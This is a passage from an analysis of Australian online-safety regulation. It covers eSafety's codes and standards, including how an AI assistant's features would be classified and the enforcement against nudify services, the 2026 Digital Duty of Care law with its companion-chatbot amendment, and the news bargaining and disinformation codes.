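Two of the undecided arguments could matter to other companies. X Corp argued that the Act lets a standard override a code only where the two are inconsistent, whereas eSafety's wording excluded codes altogether. It also argued that eSafety broke the law by not consulting on that wording. A regulator must be free to change a draft after consultation, or there would be little point in consulting. But DIGI had asked eSafety to adjust the test for services with several functions, and eSafety abolished it instead. If a court found that the failure to consult made the whole standard invalid, the standard would not bind any messaging service.

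eSafety told Information Age that the standard "remains valid and enforceable" and that it would consider its next steps. No report of an appeal had appeared by early December 2026.

Raper pointed out that eSafety could still replace the social media code through the procedure for deficient codes. If that took 571 days, as the first two standards did, a social media standard begun on the day of the ruling would take effect in March 2028. Raper also said that the Commissioner could redefine the categories, although the Act gives at least one of the powers Raper cited to the minister.

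Parliament has since taken a different approach, passing a law on 25 November 2026 that creates a general duty of care for online services, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The September draft of the law, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), applied the same duty to every category and repealed the system of codes and standards after twelve months. Applying one duty to every category would solve the problem that X Corp exposed, but X Corp's victory did not prompt the change, as the Department's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) had already proposed a duty covering all these services in May.

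### Which rules would cover a frontier developer

A company with a registered code may fall outside a tougher standard, however severe the standard is and however willing the regulator is to use it. In that case p, defined earlier as the chance that the standard will apply, is close to zero for that company. The strength of the threat therefore depends partly on how the rules define who is covered.

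Frontier AI developers would be harder to classify than X. Suppose a developer offers a single assistant that answers questions, searches the web, lets groups of people chat together and carries out tasks such as sending email as an agent. The developer also supplies the underlying model to other businesses. The table shows how each part would probably be classified under the codes and standards on the worst material.

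| Part of the product | Probable category | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Apps and websites | eSafety's standard |
| Search tool | Search engines | Industry code |
| Group chat | Messaging | eSafety's standard |
| Model supplied to businesses | Apps and websites, lowest risk tier | eSafety's standard, with very light duties |
| Agent | Unclear | Depends on what it does for the user |

If these were separate products, the developer would follow the rules for each. If they are one product, it could argue, as X Corp did, that only one set applies. Raper was comparing social media with messaging, but she reasoned more generally that a code or standard binds companies in a single section of the industry. The standard for apps and websites also does not apply where a code better fits a service's predominant purpose. A developer could claim that its assistant is mainly a search tool and follow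 the search code, which is more flexible about AI. eSafety could answer that people also use the assistant to write, program and talk about their problems. The predominant purpose test works badly for an assistant like this because it has no single main purpose.

A company can influence which rules will apply to it, because it chooses which functions to combine in a product and can help draft the code it expects to follow. Raper dismissed the fear that companies would select their own rules, on the grounds that a court decides objectively which category a service belongs to, but that is true only once the product exists.

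The same technology can also fall into a different category when a developer puts it somewhere else. Under eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026), a companion chatbot built into a social network is a feature of that network. The same chatbot on its own website would probably come under the rules for apps and websites. X already has this problem, because people have used its AI tool, Grok, to make sexual images of others without their consent and posted them on the network.

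A backstop for frontier AI could avoid most of these disputes by covering any company that develops a sufficiently capable model, whatever products the company builds with it. Legislators could also let several sets of rules apply to one product, with the strictest prevailing. Companies would lose some of the certainty that Raper valued, but they could not escape a duty by adding a feature.

### Enforcement against "nudify" services

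eSafety's enforcement of the codes and standards against AI services has so far concentrated on "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Their operators had no part in negotiating the codes, as far as anyone knows, but the rules bind them anyway, which the White House and Seoul pledges could not have done.

The first case came in September 2025, a little over eight months after the standards took effect. It involved a British company that ran some of the world's most visited nudify sites, which people had used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. eSafety put the sites' Australian traffic at about 100,000 visits a month. In eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025), Inman Grant classed the sites as "high impact generative AI" services, a category that the standard for apps and websites had added, and found that the company had broken that standard.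 eSafety's public register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, lists two failures: not doing enough to disrupt and deter child sexual exploitation material, and not giving users information about the Commissioner.

The standard allowed eSafety to seek a fine immediately, but eSafety issued a warning instead. By 27 November, 86 days after the date of the warning in the register, the company had blocked Australians from three services (Cyber Daily, *UK-based 'nudify' app maker blocks Australian access*, 2025). The services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

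In May 2026 eSafety acted against an Argentine company behind a "nudifying" service under newer codes, which had taken effect in March and require such services to keep out children. eSafety had contacted the company soon after the codes began and received no answer (eSafety, 2026). On 19 May it issued a direction to comply within 14 days, which it described as the first step in a graduated process. In June the service and two associated ones blocked Australians until they had age checks in place, according to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Another company received a direction that month and promised to comply within three weeks.

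eSafety counts seven services in all, the most widely used of their kind in Australia, that have withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The Argentine case is quite good evidence for the enforcement pyramid, because a company that had ignored a friendly approach responded to a formal direction within weeks. The timing in the British case also suggests that the warning worked, though bad publicity about the schoolchildren may have contributed.

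It is less clear how much harm this prevented. Australian traffic to the Argentine service rose sharply in the six months before eSafety acted, roughly the period after the British company's sites withdrew, and some of their users had probably moved there. Age checks also do not protect a woman whose photograph another adult uploads. The new statute addresses this gap with powers to issue removal and blocking notices against nudify apps and sites. These powers were already in force by early December, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

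eSafety has also put pressure on companies that help people find or build these tools. It is examining whether app stores and search engines are meeting their own duties, which resembles Braithwaite's advice to enlist other actors when a regulator cannot easily reach a company itself. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, changed its terms after warnings about models that people had used to make harmful content involving young Australians, Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reported. The register has no entry for Hugging Face, so eSafety seems to have achieved this informally.

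The register also lists no frontier AI developer. Those companies may be complying, or eSafety may have begun with easier targets. Nudify sites have few defenders, and a small foreign company can leave Australia without losing much.

Their departure suits the regulator, because it wants Australians to stop using them. A government whose citizens and businesses relied on a leading general-purpose assistant would be much less happy to see it withdrawn, so a developer's threat to leave would carry more weight. The withdrawal would also do less for safety, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers Australians even if nobody in Australia can use it.

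### Steps used and unused

The table shows how far up the pyramid eSafety had gone in enforcing its codes and standards by early November 2026.

| Step | Against AI services | Against other services |
|---|---|---|
| Direction to comply with a code, or formal warning | One warning in 2025 and two directions in 2026, all to nudify companies | Used |
| Undertaking enforceable in court | Never | Roblox, August 2026 |
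| Infringement notice | Never | No known use |
| Injunction | Never | No known use |
| Civil penalty | Never sought | Sought from Telegram, none won |
| Court order to shut down a service in Australia | Never | Never |

Roblox, an online games platform, gave its undertaking under the same messaging standard a week after X Corp's victory. Its commitments included making the accounts of children under 16 private by default. The Act's definition of messaging expressly includes online games, so Roblox had a weaker argument than X that the standard did not apply.

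The case against Telegram will test the standard more severely. eSafety sued the messaging company in July 2026 for allegedly failing to detect and remove known terrorist material, including video of the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million (AdNews, *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material*, 2026). Telegram intends to fight the case (Stanciuc, *Australia takes Telegram to court over terrorist content*, 2026) and could revive the arguments about validity that Raper left open. In November the court was still making procedural orders, including a ten-year ban on publishing some identities (Carolino, *Federal Court grants pseudonym orders in eSafety case against Telegram*, 2026).

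An earlier dispute with X Corp suggests how long such a case can take. eSafety has a separate power to demand safety information, which it used in February 2023 to ask Twitter (now X) how it dealt with child abuse material. The company did not answer fully. eSafety issued an infringement notice and, in December 2023, began a penalty case. X Corp challenged eSafety's use of the demand, but lost in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025. *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026) records that X Corp eventually admitted the breach. The Federal Court of Australia imposed a penalty of A$650,000 on 21 May 2026, 39 months after the demand.

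eSafety got faster results when it used the same power on smaller AI companies. It sent demands to four companion chatbot services in October 2025. By the time it published its findings in March 2026, some had improved their age checks and one had left Australia, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*.

A large developer could afford to litigate for 39 months, as X Corp did. In that time it would probably release several generations of models, and the court might be judging the safeguards on one that nobody still used. Such a company will comply at the lower steps of the pyramid only if it expects eSafety to win at the higher ones, and no court has yet imposed a penalty for breaching an Australian online safety code or standard.

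## Australia's second codes, AI companion chatbots and the move to a duty of care

Inman Grant asked the industry for a second set of codes in July 2024, days after she registered the two standards that had replaced its codes on messaging and on apps and websites. The law, the commissioner and many of the companies were the same as in the first round, but the companies had now seen her carry out her threat to impose standards. Comparing the two rounds gives a rough test of whether using a backstop once makes an industry more cooperative the next time. A third round is unlikely because Parliament passed a law in November 2026 to replace the system with a duty of care.

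### Nine drafts

The second codes aim to protect children from pornography, violent material, and material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Adults can lawfully see most of it. In an eSafety survey of children aged 10 to 15, 26% had seen sexual images or videos online and 9% had seen violent ones. The associations wrote nine codes instead of eight because they split social media into two codes, one for a network's core features and one for its messaging.

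The drafts were due on 19 December 2024. Inman Grant extended the deadline several times at the industry's request, to give it time to account for new laws in Australia and abroad. The associations submitted their drafts in February and March 2025. In April she told them none of the drafts was good enough and gave them until 20 May to submit better ones.

Inman Grant then accepted three codes, for search engines, hosting businesses and internet service providers. eSafety announced that she wanted further commitments on the other six. She was particularly concerned about app stores and device makers, because children first declare their age when they set up a phone or an account. The industry had already said it would make some of the changes, but Inman Grant repeated that she would develop mandatory standards if the final versions fell short.

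She did not have to. She registered all six on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026. The first three had taken effect in late December 2025.

The main tool in these codes is age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. The search engine code requires it for people with accounts. Search companies must also show safety messages to anyone who searches for topics such as methods of self-harm.

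### Duties on companion chatbots

A companion chatbot imitates a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The 2024 standards covered generative AI mainly as a source of illegal material, which leaves out most of what worries parents about these products. In mid-2025 Inman Grant said school nurses had told her office of children as young as 10 spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, some of them in sexual conversations. She called these reports anecdotal, but they led her to ask the industry to strengthen the chatbot provisions in its draft codes.

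The final codes require companies to protect children from sexual conversations with companion chatbots and from responses that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. In practice, a company has to control what the chatbot can produce or find out how old the user is.

The chatbot duties are the best evidence from the second round that the threat of a standard worked. Inman Grant asked for them late, and the industry agreed within about three months, when few other laws required anything similar. New York's companion chatbot law, one of the earliest, took effect two months after she registered the codes.

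The concession may also have been easy for many of the companies that made it. Small specialist firms run several of the best-known companion services, and they probably had little say in the associations' drafts. Trade associations can more easily agree to strict rules when the rules apply to businesses that are not their members. But some large companies were also building companions into their own products, so the duties did not fall only on non-members.

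### Did the standards make industry concede sooner?

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Codes submitted | 8 | 9 |
| Good enough when first submitted | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted after the next revision | 5 | 3 |
| Accepted later | 1 | 6 |
| Replaced by a standard | 2 | 0 |
| Request to registration of the last code | 17 months | 14 months |
| Request to the last rules taking effect | 32 months | 20 months |

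The second round ended better for the regulator than the first, despite a start that was no better. All nine first drafts failed, and a smaller share passed at the next attempt than in 2023. This suggests that the standards had not taught companies to take Inman Grant seriously from the beginning. However, she may have demanded more the second time, so the drafts could have been better than these figures indicate.

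The second round was also no faster than the successful part of the first. The five codes accepted in May 2023 took about 14 months from request to registration, as did the last six codes of the second round.

Much of the difference between the rounds comes from how Inman Grant responded to the revised drafts. In 2023 she gave the search engine code more time, but rejected two others and began writing standards. In 2025 she gave all six codes more time. She had good reason to be patient, since the first two standards had taken 571 days. But the record of nine codes out of nine partly reflects her willingness to keep negotiating.

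An association that expects another chance loses very little by submitting a weak draft. It learns what the regulator will insist on, and its members gain a few more months without new duties. The 2024 standards made the last step of this process more credible but did not change the earlier ones. A regulator who wanted better first drafts would have to give associations more to lose from submitting a poor one, for instance by allowing only one revision.

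The industry might also have agreed to all nine codes because their subject was easier. The hardest dispute in the first round was over scanning private files and messages, while the second codes depend mostly on age checks. Age checks raise privacy problems of their own, but they do not threaten encryption, and a company can add them without inspecting what its adult users store or send.

Companies also had to check ages for other reasons. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025, and British rules requiring pornography sites to check ages began that July. A company that has already paid for an age-checking system can accept a code that requires one at little extra cost, so C in the earlier model falls. These laws clearly affected the timetable, as the industry cited such developments when it asked for extensions. They explain less about app stores,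 device makers and chatbots. The social media codes were also among the last to pass, when they should have been among the first if the minimum age had made agreement easy.

Public pressure is harder to separate from the regulator's threat, because Inman Grant applied both together. Her press release announcing the remaining demands described ten-year-olds in sexual conversations with chatbots. A company that held out would have risked bad publicity as well as a standard imposed by the regulator.

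The government had also announced in November 2024, before the drafts were due, that it would legislate a duty of care. Agreeing to a code would not remove that prospect, which in theory gave companies less reason to agree (r in the earlier model was high). But the planned legislation also meant that the codes might not last long, so accepting them would be less of a burden. Which effect was larger cannot be determined from the timetable.

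The standards probably helped settle the final disagreements, especially over chatbots, but there is no good evidence that they made companies concede sooner.

### The Rickard review

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the ACCC, gave the government her review of the Online Safety Act in October 2024. She had seen the first round of codes and the standards but not the second-round drafts, so her case for change did not depend on how the second round went.

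The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises her reasons. She thought Australia's approach had delivered important protections but no longer suited the scale and complexity of online harm. It concentrated on removing bad material, whereas much of the danger came from how companies designed their services, for example with algorithms that amplify harmful posts or AI tools that produce fake nude images. Companies make money by keeping people engaged, so she wanted the law to give them a reason to put safety first. Britain and the European Union had already moved in this direction.

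Rickard recommended a single duty of care requiring companies to prevent foreseeable harm from their products. One expected benefit was escaping the "burdensome and complicated co-regulatory code-making framework". The regulator would write the codes itself, and companies could not treat them as a safe harbour, meaning that following a code would not count as meeting the legal duty.

Refusing a safe harbour makes sense in a field that changes quickly. A code written before companion chatbots became popular might not mention them, and under a safe harbour a company could follow it fully while ignoring an obvious danger to children. But without a safe harbour, a company that follows the code can still be penalised, so it has less certainty about what to do and less reason to help write a good code.

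Rickard also wanted much larger penalties, of A$50 million or 5% of a company's global annual turnover, whichever was greater.

The government replied on 14 April 2026. It accepted the duty of care but preferred to make the detailed rules itself, subject to parliamentary scrutiny, rather than have the regulator make codes. This might matter because Parliament can disallow a standard but not an industry code. Under the second codes, people with search engine accounts became subject to age checks without a parliamentary vote.

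It was also hard to tell who was responsible for those checks. Industry associations representing companies such as Google and Microsoft had drafted the second codes, as eSafety emphasised in a statement, but Inman Grant had rejected the earlier drafts and demanded stronger protections. Voters who disliked the result could not easily hold either the companies or the commissioner to account.

### The Digital Duty of Care

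The government published a draft law on 8 September 2026 and closed the consultation 14 days later, on 22 September, according to *Digital duty of care* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mallesons. The old system required at least 30 days of consultation on a single code or standard.

The bill passed the House of Representatives in October. The government lacked a majority in the Senate, so it made a deal with the Greens, a minor party, and the bill became law on 25 November. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reported that the final vote in the House was 97 to 43.

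Australia's Digital Duty of Care law requires online services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Companies must assess their risks every year, including those from addictive features, and let users turn off the algorithms that choose what they see. The law covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said it would not cover low-risk small businesses such as a café with a website (So, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*, 2026).

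| | Codes and standards | Duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Who works out the details | Industry associations, or eSafety if their code falls short | Each company, within rules made by the government |
| Main target | Specified kinds of material | Harmful material, conduct and design |
| Maximum fine | A$54.6 million | A$109 million or 5% of global revenue |
| Who can take a company to court | eSafety | eSafety and people who have suffered harm |

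### The chatbot amendment

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, wrote the amendment on chatbots. In June she had complained that the government's plans did too little about them, and suggested extending the under-16 social media ban to all chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy (Kate Chaney's *Chaney slams government dithering on AI policy* (2026)). The government accepted a narrower version in October, after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was alarmed that people described a chatbot as their best friend.

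The amendment extends the law to a new kind of harm to children. Companies must protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them in place of human relationships. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026) notes that a chatbot must do both to be covered. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* points out that children may still use chatbots.

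The amendment goes well beyond the second codes, which concern what a chatbot produces. A companion chatbot that never mentioned sex or self-harm could comply with the codes but still breach the amendment by urging a lonely twelve-year-old to stay and talk instead of seeing friends. Whether the amendment applies also depends on how a chatbot behaves, so it could cover a general-purpose assistant that acts like a companion.

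A rule against encouraging emotional dependence will be difficult to enforce. A regulator can search a transcript for sexual material, but dependence develops over months, and a child who talks to a chatbot all evening may already have been lonely. eSafety would probably do better to look for design choices, such as making a chatbot express sadness when a user says goodbye, than to try to prove that a chatbot made an individual child dependent.

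### Penalties and investigations

The government originally proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million, and the Greens secured the link between the penalty and 5% of global revenue. Rickard had recommended the same percentage two years earlier. The link raises the maximum only for companies with global revenue above A$2.18 billion, the point at which 5% exceeds A$109 million.

For those companies, the new maximum fine may be higher than deterrence requires. If a developer earns 2% of its revenue in Australia, a fine of 5% of global revenue would equal two and a half years of its Australian revenue, and the developer might leave the country rather than risk another fine.

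eSafety's new powers to investigate may matter more, since the main difficulty with promises about safety is finding out whether companies keep them. Under the September draft from the Department of Infrastructure, the Commissioner could summon people, question them on oath and demand documents. Anyone who refused could go to prison for up to a year. The Commissioner could also use a false identity to test a service, and could generate material with its AI tools where that was legal. An official could pose as a thirteen-year-old and see what a companion chatbot said. The draft let approved university researchers use false identities too, and allowed the government to make companies share data with them.

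The draft also allowed the Commissioner to order an app store or search engine to remove a "nudify" app, or links to it, within 24 hours. This did not depend on the app's maker complying, which matters because small foreign operators can ignore an Australian regulator more easily than Apple or Google can.

Another change is the right of individuals to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said that the original plan offered no dedicated right to compensation after harm had occurred. The new right resembles the part of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism that lets an outside party take a company to court when the regulator will not. A company could now be sued even if eSafety is short of money or reluctant to go to court. But people can usually sue only after harm has occurred, and they have to show that the service caused it, so the right suits an injury to a known child better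 than a small chance of a catastrophe.

### What happens to the codes

The new law replaces the industry codes. The September draft would repeal the Act's whole division on codes and standards 12 months after royal assent, on the same day the duty of care began. The removal powers, which the draft brought into force the day after assent, were already operating by early December 2026. So if the final law kept the same timetable, the codes and standards will lapse in late November or early December 2027.

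Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* describes a transitional year in which existing codes and standards become part of the duty. But the draft preserved only existing guidelines and authorisations and had no similar provision for codes or standards, so their contents will survive only if the government repeats them in new rules, or if eSafety and the courts treat them as part of taking "appropriate action".

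This is a risk for the rules on generative AI. The standard for apps and websites gives some AI services specific duties that eSafety can check, such as regular testing of their models. Under a general duty, a company could argue, perhaps rightly, that some other measure was just as good, and eSafety would have to dispute such claims case by case.

The old backstop has already lost most of its force because, at eSafety's previous pace, the current system would end before a new standard was ready. An industry association therefore has little reason to improve a weak code now instead of focusing on the rules that will replace it. Companies must still follow the existing codes and standards until they lapse, and repealing a law in Australia does not normally cancel liability for earlier breaches.

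### Objections to the duty

The opposition and the American government objected that the law would lead to censorship. The Liberal Party argued in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and did too little to protect journalism and free speech. The American ambassador, David Brat, said that vague definitions of harm and large penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech. He also thought the law would burden American companies disproportionately.

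The worry about speech has some force, whoever raises it. A company loses little if it blocks a lawful post or makes a chatbot refuse a reasonable question, but it could lose 5% of its revenue if it lets through something harmful. Mallesons also raised the possible chilling effect on free expression. The government accepted in its own analysis that some services might moderate more strictly than intended, and proposed to address this through guidance. The old codes were better in this respect, because a company could read them and see roughly where its duties stopped.

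Privacy is also a concern, because a company has to know which users are children before it can treat them differently. The Senate committee that examined the bill discussed the privacy and security of age checks, and whether the checks might keep people from using lawful services.

The objection about cost is harder to assess. The department estimated that the changes would cost Australian businesses A$1.408 million a year in total, which is little for a law of this reach. Foreign companies own many of the services most affected, so the estimate may leave out most of the cost.

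Others thought the duty too narrow. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the draft defined safety in terms of harmful content and conduct, and so was unlikely to cover risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which the European Union's Digital Services Act does cover. A narrow definition reduces the danger of censorship, but it would also leave out some harms that a service's design can cause.

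The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the election due in 2028. His promise weakens the threat of penalties before the duty begins. If the first penalty case started in December 2027 and took 39 months, as X Corp's did, it would end in March 2031, after the election. A company that expects the opposition to win may do the minimum and wait. Repeal would not restore the old codes unless Parliament chose to do so, so Australia could end up with neither the codes nor the duty of care.

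### Failure or development

The argument that Australia has given up on co-regulation is strong on one point, industry's role in writing the first draft. Industry associations had two chances to do this, and all 17 of their drafts fell short of what the law required. Rickard's proposal and the government's version of it both remove that role.

However, the system eventually produced 15 acceptable codes and two standards. Most had been in force for less than a year when the government published its bill, which was too little time to learn whether they reduced harm. Companies also now have age checks, risk assessments and compliance staff that they would otherwise have to create for the duty of care.

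Australia is keeping the part of its model closest to meta-regulation. Each company still has to study its own risks and choose its own safeguards, and eSafety still has to judge whether they are adequate. Australia is dropping the bargain with the industry as a whole, in which companies could avoid having the regulator write the rules for their section of the industry by writing a decent code themselves. Under the duty of care, a company gains nothing from its rivals' good behaviour and has no collective code to point to when its own product causes harm.

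## Australian threats over news payments and disinformation

While eSafety negotiated its codes, Australian ministers were threatening many of the same companies over two other matters. They wanted Google and Facebook (whose parent company became Meta in 2021) to pay publishers for news, and the large platforms to do more about false information. Both demands came from an inquiry that the ACCC, the competition regulator, finished in 2019. Parliament passed a backstop for news payments, which worked until Meta found a way around it, but never passed one for disinformation.

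### Designation

The ACCC first wanted platforms and publishers to negotiate payments voluntarily, but the talks failed. The News Media Bargaining Code, which took effect on 3 March 2021, lets the treasurer "designate" a platform, which must then bargain in good faith with registered news businesses. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, each submits a single offer and arbitrators choose between them, in a binding "final offer" process described in iTnews' *Australia's landmark media code clears parliament*. An extreme offer will probably lose to a more reasonable one, so both sides have reason to be moderate.

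No treasurer has ever designated a platform under the news bargaining code. Google and Meta signed private deals instead. Google had signed 23 and Meta 13 by the time the Australian Treasury reviewed the code in *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022). The review concluded that the companies were highly unlikely to have made these deals without the code. They signed some of them before the law took effect because they expected it.

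A platform that signed deals early could choose its partners, set its own budget and keep the terms secret. A designated platform would have had to bargain with any registered news business that wanted to, and 34 had registered by October 2022. It would also have risked having an arbitrator set the price. Designation was therefore noticeably worse for platforms than the voluntary deals, as a threat should be under Dawson and Segerson's model.

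### Facebook's news block

Before the law passed, both companies threatened to withdraw services in Australia. In January 2021 Google said it would shut its search engine there. Microsoft then said it was willing to accept the code and expand its search engine, Bing, which weakened Google's threat. By mid-February Google was signing deals with the largest publishers.

Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February, when it stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news. In the process, it blocked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Facebook's Australian managing director, Easton (2021), wrote in *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia* that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds.

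Five days later the government and Facebook reached an agreement. InDaily's *Facebook to reinstate Aussie news after government amends code* (2021) reported that platforms would get a month's notice before designation and more time to make deals before arbitration. The treasurer would also have to consider a platform's existing deals before designating it. Facebook restored the news and promised to negotiate in good faith.

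After these changes, the threat of designation remained but was easier to avoid. A platform could reduce its risk of designation by paying a few large publishers, and it would have a month to remove news if the treasurer decided to designate it anyway. Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, said at the time that the company could still decide whether Facebook carried news, and so would not automatically be forced to negotiate. The weakness Meta used in 2024 was therefore publicly known from the start.

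### What the deals were worth

Press reports put the deals at A$200 million to A$250 million a year, of which Meta paid about A$70 million. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify these figures, but the Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) notes that Treasury had received no information suggesting they were wrong. In the Melbourne Institute's *Three ways Australia can stop tech giants from walking away from journalism*, Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC when it designed the code, puts the total paid at about A$1 billion.

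Some of this money reached newsrooms. The ABC, the public broadcaster, told the Treasury's review that it had used its share to create 57 regional positions. Guardian Australia had added more than 40 journalists, though it did not attribute all of them to the deals.

The best argument that the threat succeeded is that it led to a billion dollars in payments, even though no minister ever used the power. This suggests that a backstop can be worth having even if it doesn't last. But the companies decided who benefited. Meta refused to deal with SBS, another public broadcaster, or with The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, although Google paid both. Commercial Radio Australia said that 95% of commercial radio networks had failed to get a deal with Meta, and 90% with Google.

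Meta appeared to stop negotiating in the second half of 2021, a few months after the law took effect. It told the review that its budget was limited and that some publishers would inevitably get nothing. In May 2022 Sims recommended that the government designate Meta, according to Mediaweek's *Rod Sims recommends Meta be designated under Media Code in new report* (2022). The government did not. Once Meta had satisfied the largest publishers, ministers had much less reason to confront it on behalf of the rest.

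### Meta declines to renew

In early 2024 Meta announced that it would close Facebook's news tab and let its three-year deals with publishers expire, because people did not come to Facebook for news. Ministers called this a "dereliction" of Meta's commitment to Australian news, according to UTS's *Self-deprecating and inconsistent* (2024). That June, Nine Entertainment, one of the publishers Meta had paid, announced 200 job cuts, 90 of them in editorial.

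The treasurer could still have designated Meta, but the code covers only platforms that carry news, so Meta could have escaped it by removing news altogether. The government also had good reason not to designate Meta, because the Treasury feared that removing news would hurt every publisher, including small ones that had never received a deal but relied on Facebook to reach readers.

Events in Canada had made Meta's position more believable. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta blocked news there from August. Google threatened to do the same and then settled, as Fortune (2023) reported. Canadians still could not see news companies' posts on Instagram in 2026, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* (2026). By 2024 Meta had months of experience without news in a comparable country, rather than having to guess at the effects as it had in 2021.

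In the earlier model of threats, the cost of leaving limits what any threat can achieve. Here the relevant cost was that of dropping news, which was far lower than the cost of leaving Australia and differed between the two companies facing the law. Sims argues that Google cannot run a search engine without news. Google did renew many of its deals, but it signed some for only one year and at much lower prices while the government worked on a replacement law, according to Capital Brief's *Google strikes cut-price deals with publishers amid regulatory delays*. Google may have valued news less by then, but publishers had little to bargain with while the government's next move was unclear.

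### A charge that applies without news

The government announced the News Bargaining Incentive as a remedy in December 2024, and Parliament passed it on 20 August 2026, almost 30 months after Meta's announcement. It applies to search and social media companies whether or not they carry news. To be covered, a company must have more than A$250 million in relevant Australian advertising revenue and at least 10 million monthly Australian users for search or 5 million for social media. The government first proposed a charge of 2.25% on all of a company's Australian revenue. It later narrowed the base to digital advertising revenue but raised the rate to 2.5% and then 2.75%, according to *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026) by CCIA, an American lobby group for technology companies.

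A company can reduce the charge by paying publishers. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar paid to a small or medium one takes off A$2. Payments to any one publisher can offset at most a quarter of the charge, and the company must pay at least eight publishers to get any reduction. The table applies these rules to an imaginary platform with A$2 billion in Australian advertising revenue, which would owe A$55 million.

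| What the platform does | Paid to publishers | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs no deals | A$0 | A$55 million | A$55 million |
| Pays eight large publishers | A$36.7 million | A$0 | A$36.7 million |
| Pays eight small or medium publishers | A$27.5 million | A$0 | A$27.5 million |
| Pays only seven large publishers | A$36.7 million | A$55 million | A$91.7 million |

Refusing to deal therefore costs at least 50% more than dealing. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*, the company also cannot deduct the charge from its taxable income. Any money collected goes to the news industry, so publishers get paid either way. Ministers no longer have to decide whether to punish a company that refuses, so their hesitation can no longer protect it as it protected Meta.

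Meta argues that Australia's news bargaining charge breaches the country's free trade agreement with the United States and could provoke an American response, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*. CCIA wants Australia to repeal the law and Washington to prepare trade measures. The Next Web's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026) reported that a minister seemed relaxed about platforms leaving because Australia is so profitable for them. That confidence is reasonable, since the companies sell billions of dollars' worth of advertising there, but their profits do not remove the threat of tariffs.

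Companies might also change the product. The charge covers a search engine that uses AI to summarise its results, but not a standalone AI service that answers questions without searching the internet, according to KPMG's *Australia* (2026). The law firm summary JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026) adds that a service relying solely or primarily on large language models is not a search service. Google could pay less and less if its users moved from search to its Gemini assistant. Anti-avoidance rules would stop a scheme designed to escape the charge, but might not apply to an ordinary change in what people use.

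The law is too new to judge by its results. Deals count only if a company signs them before its reporting period ends. For Meta and Google, the first such deadline since the law passed is 31 December 2026.

### The disinformation code

In December 2019 the government asked the major platforms to write a voluntary code on disinformation, and asked the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the communications regulator, to report on whether the platforms' efforts were adequate. DIGI, the association that later helped write the online safety codes, published the code on 22 February 2021, during Facebook's news block. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and TikTok were among the first to sign.

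Every signatory had to take some measures against harmful false information and publish a report each year, but could choose which of the other commitments to accept. The original code covered only false information that posed a "serious and imminent" threat of harm, which excluded falsehoods that cause harm slowly, such as a rumour that puts people off vaccines over time.

From October 2021, members of the public could complain to DIGI that a company had broken its commitments, but not that a particular post was false. A small independent committee heard serious complaints, and its strongest penalty was to remove a company from the list of signatories.

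The committee expelled one company, X (formerly Twitter). Before Australia's October 2023 referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, X removed a tool that let users report political misinformation. The campaign group Reset Australia complained, and the committee expelled X in November after it did not cooperate. This made the code tougher than some voluntary schemes, such as the American chemical industry's programme, which had never expelled a member for falling short. But expulsion only released X from promises it had already shown it was willing to break.

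ACMA gave the government its first review in June 2021. It welcomed the code but objected to the narrow definition of harm and to letting companies choose their commitments. The companies' reports also contained too little data about Australia to show whether their measures worked. ACMA asked for the power to demand information from platforms, and for reserve powers to register industry codes and write binding standards if those codes failed. In its 2023 and 2024 reviews, it found some improvement in the code but still too little evidence of results.

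The conservative Coalition government promised in March 2022 to legislate these powers. It lost office that May, and the Labor government took up the plan. In December 2022, with a law expected, DIGI widened the code to cover "serious and credible" threats, which addressed one of ACMA's complaints. The theory predicts that an industry will make this kind of change to avoid stricter rules, though the companies may have thought it sensible anyway.

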